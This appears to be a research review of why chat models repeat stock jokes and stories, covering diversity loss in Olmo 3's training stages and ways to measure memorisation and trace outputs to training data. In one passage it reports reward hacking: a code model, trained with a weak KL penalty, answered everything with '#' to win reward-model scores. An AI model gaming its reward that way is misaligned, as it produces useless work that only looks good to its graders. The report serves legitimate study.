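- **Think** reasons in writing before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples from just two teacher models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards followed.
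- **Instruct** answers directly. It started from Think's fine-tuned model and had a second round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples, without reasoning traces and from more sources, including several GPT models. It then had DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that skipped fine-tuning and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

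The table shows the share of the base model's variety that remains after each training stage. The figures in the story column are derived from the embedding distances in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Average of 15 tasks | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 100% | 100% |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 38% | 44% |
| Think, after DPO | 34% | 38% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 38% | 37% |
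| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 62% | 51% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 39% | 42% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 34% | 37% |
| RL-Zero | 93% | 97–101% |

The Think model lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages hardly changed the total. The Instruct model was 38 per cent below the base model after fine-tuning and lost another 23 percentage points in DPO. At first sight, fine-tuning caused most of the loss in Think, while Instruct lost its variety more gradually.

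Instruct's fine-tuning, however, started from Think's fine-tuned model, which had already fallen from 100 per cent to 38, and brought it back up to 62. Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed variety in one case and restored some of it in the other, which is strong evidence that the method alone doesn't determine the result.

Both lineages had lost about half or more of the base model's variety in stories by the end of fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it by a further 6 points in Think and 9 in Instruct. This fits the story-word counts by Hamilton and Mimno, who found that most of the stories containing a core word were in the fine-tuning data.

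RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but this does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of lost variety. Its stories may have stayed varied because training hardly changed them. None of its rewards was for creative writing, and a model acting as judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97 per cent for Think and Instruct.

Three of the six RL-Zero models each lost between 44 and 51 per cent of the base model's variety on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. These were one of the two code models, the model trained to follow instructions and the model trained on the general mixture. The two mathematics models and the other code model, which the developers trained for longer, lost almost none. Reinforcement learning can evidently make ordinary answers much less varied, but the kind of reward alone doesn't explain when it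 does.

The experiment also doesn't test RLHF in the strict sense, which uses a reward model fitted to human choices. Olmo 3's preference tuning was DPO, and its reinforcement learning used checkable rewards with no KL penalty. It is unknown how RLHF would have affected the same fine-tuned models.

### Why two teachers might matter more than the method

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so a perfect student would be exactly as varied as its examples. Suppose each teacher model has an effective number of two jokes, no two teachers share a joke, and all contribute equally to the examples. A perfect student of two teachers would then have an effective number of four jokes, and a perfect student of ten would have 20. Karouzos and colleagues explain Think's early collapse this way, and recommend that developers who want variety draw examples from several models with different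 training.

More teachers would help less if they all tended to give the same answers, as many chat models do. The evidence for the explanation is also indirect, because the two lineages differed in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data contained no reasoning traces, covered tasks such as calling software functions, and was used after the Think data, not instead of it. A clean test would use the same prompts and starting model, and change only which teachers wrote the answers.

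The broader data didn't help everywhere either. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the Think model was slightly more varied after fine-tuning than the Instruct model. The same was true on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about format.

Fine-tuning may also remove variety that its examples contain. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the loss to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. If so, a larger group of teachers would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

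Both lineages ended at nearly the same level, 38 and 34 per cent, which is a harder problem for the teacher explanation. Instruct's broader data gave it more variety until DPO removed most of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but not the final level.

They suggest a reason why DPO had so little effect on Think. When a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to that answer, and training on the difference changes little. DPO can remove more variety from a model that has more to begin with. If this is right, whichever stage comes first removes most of the variety, and skipping that stage would leave the other to remove it instead.

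The researchers also tested whether Think loses variety because it reasons before it answers. They filled in an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. They report that this didn't recover any variety, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, not in the format.

That is roughly true for stories, where the embedding distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, less than half the base model's. But the paper's own figures for summaries contradict its general claim. On Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose sharply for two sets of news articles. The quality of the summaries fell too, so some of the recovered variety may come from bad summaries.

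### Different words for the same story

The average embedding distance across all tasks fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, while the variety of wording stayed about the same or rose. This is probably because a story's meaning depends heavily on a few early choices, such as the hero, the place and the problem, while its wording depends on hundreds of small ones. A model can write about a lighthouse keeper with a secret almost every time and still describe the sea differently in each story.

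Training also does little to make a model settle on exact wording. Two stories by the same teacher model may share a plot but not their sentences, so a student model that imitates them learns to favour the plot more strongly than any particular phrasing. In preference tuning, a rater who likes hopeful endings will probably like them in many different wordings.

The trained models' stories stayed varied by the contradiction test, but the test may overstate variety. It compares the sentences of two stories in order, so "Elias climbed the stairs" and "Mara stayed below" could count as a contradiction even if the two stories have the same plot.

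Embeddings may miss some of the sameness too. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, looked at stories' emotional arcs (how the mood rises and falls) and types of opening. Both became less varied, even in models whose developers had used training methods meant to preserve diversity. A method can therefore improve the usual scores while stories still begin and develop in the same way.

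### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model can lose variety simply by making fewer mistakes. If a base model gives seven different wrong answers to a sum and the trained model gives none, the drop in variety is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from real narrowing on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers, then again among the correct ones only. Writing D for these distances, the share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

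$$\text{share}=\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{base}}-D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{trained}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{base}}-D_{\text{all}}^{\text{trained}}}$$

For example, if the distance among all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the distance among correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.08, the share is 0.12 divided by 0.20, or 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

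The shares varied widely between tasks. On IFEval, 83 per cent of the loss remained among correct answers, compared with 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on one set of programming problems and under 10 per cent on another. The collapse can therefore be harmful on some tasks and act as quality control on others.

The narrowing shows in a voting test, which takes the most common of a model's 16 answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56 per cent of the time, and voting raised that by 24 points. Think was right 93 per cent of the time and gained only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly identical and voting rarely changed the result. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made all the models less accurate, since the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

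Nobody can split the loss in stories this way, because stories aren't correct or incorrect. Some of the base model's variety surely came from stories that rambled or became incoherent, as the judge's strong preference for the trained models suggests. The 63 per cent loss is therefore an upper estimate of how many good possibilities disappeared, at least by this measure. Even so, removing bad stories wouldn't by itself make the good ones more alike.

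### The chat format narrows answers too

A chat product puts a user's request in a template before passing it to the model, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template affects variety. They gave five chat models the same requests with and without it, at a temperature of 1, and left the models' weights unchanged.

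In one test, they asked for a random news item 1,024 times. A model's headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects without the template, but nearly all were about science when it was used. Across five models and nine tasks, omitting the template gave more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. For stories based on prompts from r/WritingPrompts, the embedding distance was 18 to 37 per cent higher without the template. For a set of short everyday stories, the distance was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high.

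The conversational layout mattered more than the particular markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even plain "user" and "assistant" labels made answers less varied than a bare request did. Yun and colleagues suggest that the layout triggers habits from fine-tuning, where nearly every example had the same format. The template also made the models more certain about the early part of an answer, which usually sets a story's subject.

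Some of the extra variety may again be poor quality. Without the template, a model may be less likely to treat the text as a request, and the researchers found that matching the training format was crucial for tasks such as GSM8K and IFEval. Still, the same weights gave noticeably more varied answers when the request was formatted differently, which qualifies the claim that the collapse is fixed in the weights. Training may hide some of the variety rather than remove it.

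The template also complicates comparisons between stages. If a researcher gives the chat model a template and the base model bare text, the measured loss of variety reflects both the format and the training. Users still experience the whole loss, because they always get the template.

### Is it right to blame RLHF?

The claim that RLHF causes the repetition is partly right. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, RLHF clearly reduced variety compared with the model it started from, and GX-Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. But models can lose variety without RLHF. Text-davinci-002 was repetitive without it, and Olmo 3 lost about two-thirds of its variety with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and checkable rewards. The largest drop in the variety of Olmo 3's stories came before any preference tuning.

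RLHF may still have contributed to that drop indirectly. Olmo's fine-tuning examples came from finished models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, whose own training included human or model preferences. If preference tuning gave those models their stock stories, a model trained to imitate them would lose variety during supervised fine-tuning, even though preference tuning was the original cause. To separate this inherited effect from the effect of supervised fine-tuning itself, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of a base model on stories by many people and another on stories by a few chat models, then apply the same RLHF to both. None of these studies ran that experiment, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the intermediate versions of their models that outsiders would need to find where commercial products lose variety.

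## What a chat model memorises from pretraining and from fine-tuning

A model may learn its answers in one stage of training and have their range narrowed in another. The scarecrow joke was already old when ChatGPT told it, but nobody has found an original for the story of Elias in the lighthouse. To trace either one, researchers have to establish what the model memorised and when, and they use "memorised" in several ways.

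*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) separates memorisation from extraction. Memorisation means that a model's weights store a text in some form, and extraction means that the model produces it, so a model can memorise a joke without ever telling it. Most studies can only observe extraction, so their results are a lower bound on how much a model has memorised.

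### Verbatim, approximate and counterfactual memorisation

The strictest definition is verbatim memorisation. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and had it pick the most probable token at every step. They counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Many one-line jokes are shorter than 50 tokens, so the standard test doesn't suit them.

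Approximate memorisation allows small differences. A common measure is the normalised edit distance, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "It had too many problems." to "It has too many problems." replaces one character out of 25, a distance of 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.1, that version would count as memorised, but a paraphrased punch line would not.

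Both definitions can wrongly count an output as memorised. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, give the example of a programmer who has typed "range(10". Any competent model will add the closing bracket. The result may match a training example exactly, but a model could produce it without having seen that example.

Counterfactual memorisation deals with this by asking what would have happened without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (a different Zhang from the two named earlier), define it for a document x as

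$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\left[M(A(S),x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\left[M(A(S),x)\right]$$

Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. The first average is over models trained on the document, and the second is over control models trained without it. The second average shows how much of the document a model can predict without having trained on it.

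The researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the data, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 hadn't. A news notice written in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than the other models did. Two formulaic reports about stock options scored less than 0.04, because models that hadn't trained on one report had trained on many others like it.

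Training hundreds of copies of a commercial chat model is too expensive, so Pappu and colleagues use one fixed control model that saw none of the examples under test. They count an example as memorised only if the trained model's output comes within an edit distance of 0.1 of it and the control model's output doesn't.

Famous jokes score low on counterfactual memorisation. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39 across about 38,000 news articles that had near-duplicates in the training data. If one web page with the scarecrow joke were removed from the training data, a model would still learn the joke from the others. A model can therefore memorise the joke under the verbatim definition even though no single copy is counterfactually memorised. A more useful control would be a model trained without any copy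 of the joke.

### Why famous jokes stick

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models, on passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in its training data. Each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages that a model could complete word for word. A model ten times larger could complete about 19 percentage points more of the passages.

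They also needed to rule out that the passages were just easy to complete, so they tested GPT-2, an older family trained on a different web collection. A GPT-2 model completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 got right were mostly number sequences, common phrases and the same few tokens repeated.

These tests give the model a long opening, which makes recall much easier. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33 per cent of the test passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent after 450. "Tell me a joke" contains none of the joke's words, so what models produce without an opening is more relevant here.

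Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let small models write freely and searched the output for 100-character strings from the training data. A string with ten copies in the training data came up about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, so frequency rose roughly with the cube of the number of copies. If the same rule held for jokes, a joke on 300 web pages would come up 27 times as often as a joke on 100.

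Popularity on the web can't fully explain the 2023 joke counts. ChatGPT told each of its four favourite jokes between 119 and 140 times. If the number of tellings rose with the cube of the number of copies in the training data, the four jokes' copy counts would have to be within 6 per cent of one another, which would be a coincidence. Kandpal and colleagues also tested base models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, whereas ChatGPT had been through post-training, which could have changed the relative frequency of jokes it had already memorised.

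Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, but their methods can easily miss short jokes. According to Kandpal and colleagues, most web collections at the time dropped a page only if all of it matched another page. They also tested a model whose developers had removed repeated strings from within pages, and it copied about 20 times less training text. However, that method only removed strings of at least 50 tokens, so a 30-token joke on a thousand otherwise different pages would have stayed in all of them.

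Older studies relied on duplicates already on the web, but text that people repeat often may also be easy to learn. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing passages at random and inserting them into the training data between 0 and 256 times. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger dataset memorised the passages less, so memorisation depends on a text's share of the data as well as the number of copies.

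Memorisation also depended on when the researchers inserted the texts. The finished model hadn't retained texts they inserted only during the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they inserted them only during the last quarter than when they spread them throughout. People keep reposting famous jokes, so a model probably sees them throughout pretraining and has little chance to forget them. Post-training comes last, which might help the model retain those examples too, but Wei and colleagues studied only pretraining.

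A model can learn what a text contains without seeing identical copies of it. Wei and colleagues trained some models on biographies that were worded differently each time, and these models could supply the personal details. At high levels of repetition, the larger model did better on questions that gave only the person's name when it had been trained on reworded biographies than when it had been trained on identical copies. Puns also circulate in many wordings, so a model may learn that a bicycle is "two-tired" without learning one fixed version of the joke. This could be why ChatGPT told the joke in two different wordings.

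*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes reciting text that occurs very often in the training data, reconstructing text that follows a predictable template, and recollecting text that occurs only rarely. The scarecrow joke looks like recitation. The jokes in which a cookie, a banana or a computer goes to the doctor share a template, so a model could reconstruct parts of them.

### Memorisation in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and direct preference learning

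The most careful measurements of memorisation in post-training come from computer code. Pappu and colleagues had Google's Gemini Ultra write 6,554 Python examples about cryptography, then used them at different stages of training smaller models. In some they planted invented file paths, such as a folder with a person's name in it. Each path appeared in about 15 examples. The table shows how often the finished model reproduced a line of code or a planted path:

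| How the examples were used | Model | Lines of code | Planted file paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model in RLHF | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning (IPO) | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning (IPO) | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, is a relative of DPO that also trains directly on preference data.

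The low figures for RLHF make sense, because the model being tuned is never trained on the text that the reward model learned from. It receives only a score, which carries very little information about a particular line of code. The model also memorised less than 0.5 per cent of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through the data. The figure stayed below 1 per cent with the much larger Gemini Pro and ordinary language instead of code.

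Direct preference learning puts the preferred text itself into the training objective, so it can teach a model to copy that text. This doesn't fully explain why IPO memorised lines of code about as often as supervised fine-tuning did but hardly any of the file paths, and Pappu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The IPO tests also used different models from the RLHF tests.

If chat models memorise jokes the way they memorise code, a model trained with RLHF is unlikely to memorise the jokes that people compared to train its reward model. DPO on the same comparisons could make the model memorise the preferred jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that ChatGPT had memorised its jokes in training, perhaps during RLHF. It seems more likely that ChatGPT had learned them earlier and that RLHF made it tell them more often.

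Text memorised in fine-tuning can survive the RLHF that follows. Of 319 lines of code that one fine-tuned model had memorised, 43 to 47 per cent were still memorised after RLHF, across the three KL penalties the researchers used. That is less than the paper's abstract suggests, which states that examples remain memorised "in the majority of cases". However, some of the other lines may have survived in a slightly altered form, since the researchers counted any edit distance above 0.1 as forgotten.

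The fine-tuned model reproduced a planted file path in 54.8 per cent of its completions. After RLHF, the figure was still 54.8 per cent with the strongest penalty, but it was 46.8 per cent with a weaker one and 12.6 per cent with the weakest. A strong penalty therefore also preserves text that the fine-tuned model had memorised.

### Post-training examples that come back in other words

The edit distances used for code may miss a lot of memorised prose. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2's 939,000 fine-tuning examples are also public. The researchers had the 13-billion-parameter version generate many texts resembling its post-training data, then looked for the fine-tuning example closest to each text.

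One generated text was a multiple-choice question with the same sum, correct answer and working as a fine-tuning example, but all four wrong options were different. The string similarity was 0.70, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9, so string matching would have missed the match. The embedding similarity was 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the memorised examples they found using embeddings.

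Their definition of memorisation is broader than the others, because it includes reproducing the training data's patterns and templates. They had no control model either. A model that had learned to write arithmetic questions might produce a close match to one it had never seen, but it would be unlikely to produce the same sum and the same working by chance. Stories are harder to judge, because two stories about lighthouse keepers could have very similar embeddings even if neither writer had read the other's.

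The model reproduced some fine-tuning examples much more closely than others. These tended to resemble text from earlier training or to appear in several versions in the fine-tuning data. A well-known joke would probably meet both conditions, since it is common on the web and people who write example answers are likely to think of it.

Barbero and colleagues also found signs that models memorise questions during reinforcement learning. They tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning with checkable rewards directly to a Qwen 2.5 base model. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word, including one about dividing polynomials. This is surprising because the training rewards the model's answers, and the model never has to write the questions. For some questions, the probability that the model would generate them had risen a millionfold,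 from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

This doesn't contradict the figure of under 0.5 per cent from Pappu and colleagues, because Barbero and colleagues report examples and changes in probability for these questions, not a comparable rate of memorisation. A probability of 10⁻⁵ is also still very low. The increase might not be specific to the training questions, since practice at mathematics could make any question of the same kind more probable. Barbero and colleagues could have tested this by measuring the change in probability for similar questions that the developers hadn't used.

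Copied examples may also pass from one model to another. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 texts that the method had produced, and it did about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data. They conclude that distillation partly trains the student model on the teacher's own training data. Xiong and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had formally analysed whether distillation passes memorised text from teacher to student.

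### Does fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rather than reinforcement learning (RL), makes models copy. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

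Fine-tuning lowered the success rate under the new card rules from 11.5 to 3.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city, using compass directions in training and then left and right. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy per step from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8.

A footnote in the paper defines memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but these tests measure generalisation. A fine-tuned model that still counts a king as 10 has learned a rule too rigidly, and the equation it writes may not appear anywhere in its training data. The results are good evidence that this fine-tuning generalised badly, but they don't show how much text either method makes a model copy.

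Even the claim about generalisation depends on the data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning often give reinforcement learning more examples. In their own mathematics training, reinforcement learning used eight answers per problem and fine-tuning used one. When they gave each method about 138,000 answers in total, fine-tuning did about as well on general reasoning tasks, and it did better with the best mixture of answer sources. However, 90 per cent of the answers in that mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't mean that fine-tuning could have replaced reinforcement learning.

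The findings by Pappu and colleagues are more relevant to repeated jokes than the slogan is. They support the narrower claim that a model reproduces much more text from its supervised fine-tuning examples than from the data used to train the reward model in RLHF.

### Three routes to a stock output

A stock output could be a pretraining text that post-training selects, a fine-tuning example that the model copies, or a learned habit with no source text. Each explanation makes different predictions:

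| | Selected pretraining text | Copied fine-tuning example | Learned habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching text | Many copies in the pretraining data | In the fine-tuning data, and rare elsewhere | None for the answer as a whole |
| Base model | Can already complete the text | Can't complete it | May favour some of its elements |
| Repeated answers | Nearly the same wording | Nearly the same wording | The same elements in new wording |
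| Removing one source | Changes almost nothing | May end the repetition | Changes almost nothing |

Post-training can select a text the model has already memorised just by making the model more likely to produce it. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) give direct evidence that this can happen in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. They found that reinforcement learning on unrelated factual questions made models reproduce text from pretraining more often.

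The jokes are mostly consistent with memorisation from pretraining, since nearly all the frequent ones exist on the web in the same wording. But outsiders couldn't test the base model to see whether it already produced the scarecrow joke more often than others, or could at least complete it from the first few words.

A chat model may also copy jokes from its fine-tuning data, but this is hard to distinguish from fine-tuning selecting a joke the model memorised in pretraining. OpenAI's early fine-tuning data included answers written by people, and someone may well have written down the scarecrow joke. That example could have taught the model which of the many jokes it had already memorised to tell when asked for one, much as adding a single metaphor could change the result in the experiment by Fortier and colleagues.

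A few of the jokes, such as those about the frog's car and the money in the blender, don't seem to be memorised from either pretraining or fine-tuning. They look more like reconstructions from a template, which a model can repeat as reliably as a real joke.

A model can learn a habit through reinforcement learning without copying it from existing text, because it trains on its own answers. In an extreme case reported by Pappu and colleagues, a model trained with a weak KL penalty ended up answering everything with the single character "#". In Python, "#" marks a comment, and comments made up 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the reward model's training examples. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to score comments highly. The chat model had learned to get a good score without memorising any of those comments.

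Reinforcement learning can also make a model memorise more specific things it has invented. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models to reason in writing before answering factual questions, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. If a model wrote in its reasoning that Mount Everest was in Arizona but still gave the right answer, training reinforced the false statement as well.

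The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about their own false statements. After training had rewarded a statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had corrected itself later in the same reasoning. The statements also became more probable as free text, which matters because a model may choose a statement from a list without volunteering it.

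A detail in a story could become established in the same way. If a model happens to write about a lighthouse and the story scores well, training reinforces the lighthouse along with whatever made the story good. This is an inference from results on factual questions, where the effect was about five percentage points, far smaller than the change in Olmo's stories.

Habit still explains the stories best. If models were copying one lighthouse story, the wording and the hero's name should stay much the same, but the name differs between models and the plot recurs in new sentences. It is also hard to explain by simple copying why lighthouses appear so much more often in Olmo's output than in its training stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted words and didn't search for whole matching stories, so some passages could still be copies.

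The control-model test would probably not trace the repetition to any one of the 3,053 post-training stories that contain one of the stock words. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues extended their definition to measure how much one training document improves a model's predictions of a different text. The effect was close to zero for most pairs, and the strongest effects came from documents almost identical to the text. Removing any one lighthouse story would therefore probably change very little, as would removing one copy of the scarecrow joke. Removing all the lighthouse stories might end the repetition, but they are different texts that share a pattern, unlike the identical copies of the joke.

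Parts of a single story can also have different origins. Olmo may well have copied the name Elara from its fine-tuning examples even if it copied none of their plots. Claude's recurring title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", is fixed enough to be a memorised phrase, but the stories that follow it vary too much to be memorised.

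## Telling a copied output from a new one

Some of the jokes that Jentzsch and Kersting collected from ChatGPT in January 2023 are neither plain copies nor clearly new. Five of them make useful test cases for the methods researchers use to look for a source:

| Why did the ... | Punch line | Times told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ... chicken cross the playground? | To get to the other slide. | 33 |
| ... duck cross the playground? | To get to the other slide. | 1 |
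| ... man put his watch in the blender? | He wanted to make time fly. | 2 |
| ... man put his money in the blender? | He wanted to make time fly. | 2 |
| ... man put his money in the blender? | He wanted to make liquid assets. | 6 |

The duck joke and the joke about money and time are altered versions of the others. The pun in the joke about money and time fails without the watch. Jentzsch and Kersting explain this joke as a mixture of the watch joke and one about a man who puts his money in the freezer because he wants "cold hard cash". The joke about liquid assets is a more likely source, since it begins with exactly the same question.

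Whether any of these counts as a copy depends partly on what has to match. It could be the words, the pun, or only the template, such as "Why did the [animal] cross the [place]? To get to the other [thing]."

### Searching the web

A researcher who has only the joke can search the web for its exact wording, in quotation marks, to find pages that contain it. Jentzsch and Kersting used this method to identify the slide joke and the other frequent jokes as old.

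A page can be the source only if it existed before the model's training data ended. A later page may contain the model's own output. This risk was small when ChatGPT was new, but it is serious now. A search for the duck joke today could lead to Jentzsch and Kersting's paper, which prints it. The paper gives no dates for the pages they found. Even if a page is early enough, an older model may have written it.

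An empty search results page is weak evidence that a joke is new. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) point out in *OLMoTrace* that search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit. An exact search for the whole duck joke would also miss the chicken version, although a search for the punch line alone would find it.

### Changing the joke or the request

A researcher who can query the model can change part of a joke or request and see whether the answer changes to fit. For example, the researcher could ask why the chicken crossed the car park instead of the playground. If the punch line is still "to get to the other slide", the model is reciting, because a car park has no slide.

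ChatGPT's own variants work a little like this test. When it replaced the chicken with a duck, the old punch line still worked because the pun depends on the playground, so the duck joke doesn't show that ChatGPT could adapt a pun. ChatGPT also replaced the watch with money, which required a new punch line, but it kept the old one.

Jentzsch and Kersting also asked ChatGPT for jokes on particular subjects. In its joke about machine learning, an algorithm crossed the road "to get to the other side of the training data set", which keeps the template but has no pun. Its joke about physics students, in which a student broke up with a lab partner because "there was no chemistry", worked better. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT adapted it from an old joke about a physics teacher and a biology teacher, so even a joke that works on the requested subject may be based on an existing one.

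In another experiment, they altered the jokes and asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each one was. They removed the pun from 19 of the 25 frequent jokes but kept the question-and-answer format and the odd characters, and ChatGPT still called eight of them jokes. They also rewrote all 25 as single sentences with the pun intact, such as "The tomato turned red because it saw the salad dressing." ChatGPT didn't mention humour for 12 of these. This suggests that it relied heavily on the format. However, the question was very open, and "a declarative sentence" is a correct answer to it.

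In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) ran a larger, more direct test on seven models. They took 200 puns, such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" (drag on), and replaced the word that carries the pun. "Dragon" became "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". They then asked the models whether each sentence contained a pun.

GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly answered no for only 59 per cent of the sentences with a replacement like "prolong" and 33 per cent of those with a sound-alike like "brag gone". The models were right more than 80 per cent of the time on random sentences without puns, so they weren't just answering yes to everything.

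The results are consistent with models recognising the shape of a familiar joke without checking whether the pun still works. But Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that a model may instead silently correct "brag gone" to "drag on" and judge the corrected sentence. The test also measures how well models recognise puns, which may differ from how they produce them, and the models tested are now about two years old. *A good pun is its own reword* (2024) also found that the wording of the question easily influences most models' answers about whether a text is a pun.

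Researchers can also choose requests that make copying difficult. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a competition that required jokes responding to a given headline or containing given words. If the headline is newer than the model's training data, the model can't have memorised a joke about it, though it may still reuse an old joke template.

### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, a researcher can search it directly. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts how often a phrase appears in 1.4 trillion tokens of text, in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

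Suppose the entire collection is the phrase "to get to the other side". It has six starting positions, one for each word, and the index puts them in this order:

| Text from this position to the end | Starts at word |
| --- | --- |
| get to the other side | 2 |
| other side | 5 |
| side | 6 |
| the other side | 4 |
| to get to the other side | 1 |
| to the other side | 3 |

To look up "to get to the other slide", the program finds where the phrase would belong in the list, between the last two rows. Texts with the same opening words are next to each other, so the longest match must be in one of these two rows. The phrase shares five words with the row above it and one with the row below, so the longest match is "to get to the other".

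The real index sorts by token numbers instead of letters, but it works the same way. Because the list is in order, each comparison halves the part left to search, so a list of 4.6 trillion positions would take only about 42 comparisons.

OLMoTrace applies this method to a chat model's answers. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including the post-training examples. The tool highlights phrases in an answer that match the data exactly and shows the documents that contain them. It finds the longest match from every starting point in the answer and discards any that lie inside a longer one. It then keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long matches with rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each, chosen at random if there are more. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

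These rules suit long answers better than jokes. A match can't cross a line break, so the tool treats a question and a punch line on separate lines as two texts. For a joke of 20 tokens or fewer, it would keep only one match.

Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming variables and other parts of it. OLMoTrace did better than another method on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower. Each new name splits a long match into short ones that many documents share. Using "duck" in the chicken joke has the same effect.

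A match has to be long or unusual to be good evidence of copying. "To get to the other" occurs in many texts that have nothing to do with the joke. Even a complete match can be a coincidence when there are few sensible ways to write something. In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), models edited satirical headlines to make them serious, and few of the results matched edits that people had already made. Most of the matches were simple changes that the models might have produced without copying. Someone who wants a pun on "the other side" may also think of "slide" without having heard the joke. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace finds as the cause of an answer.

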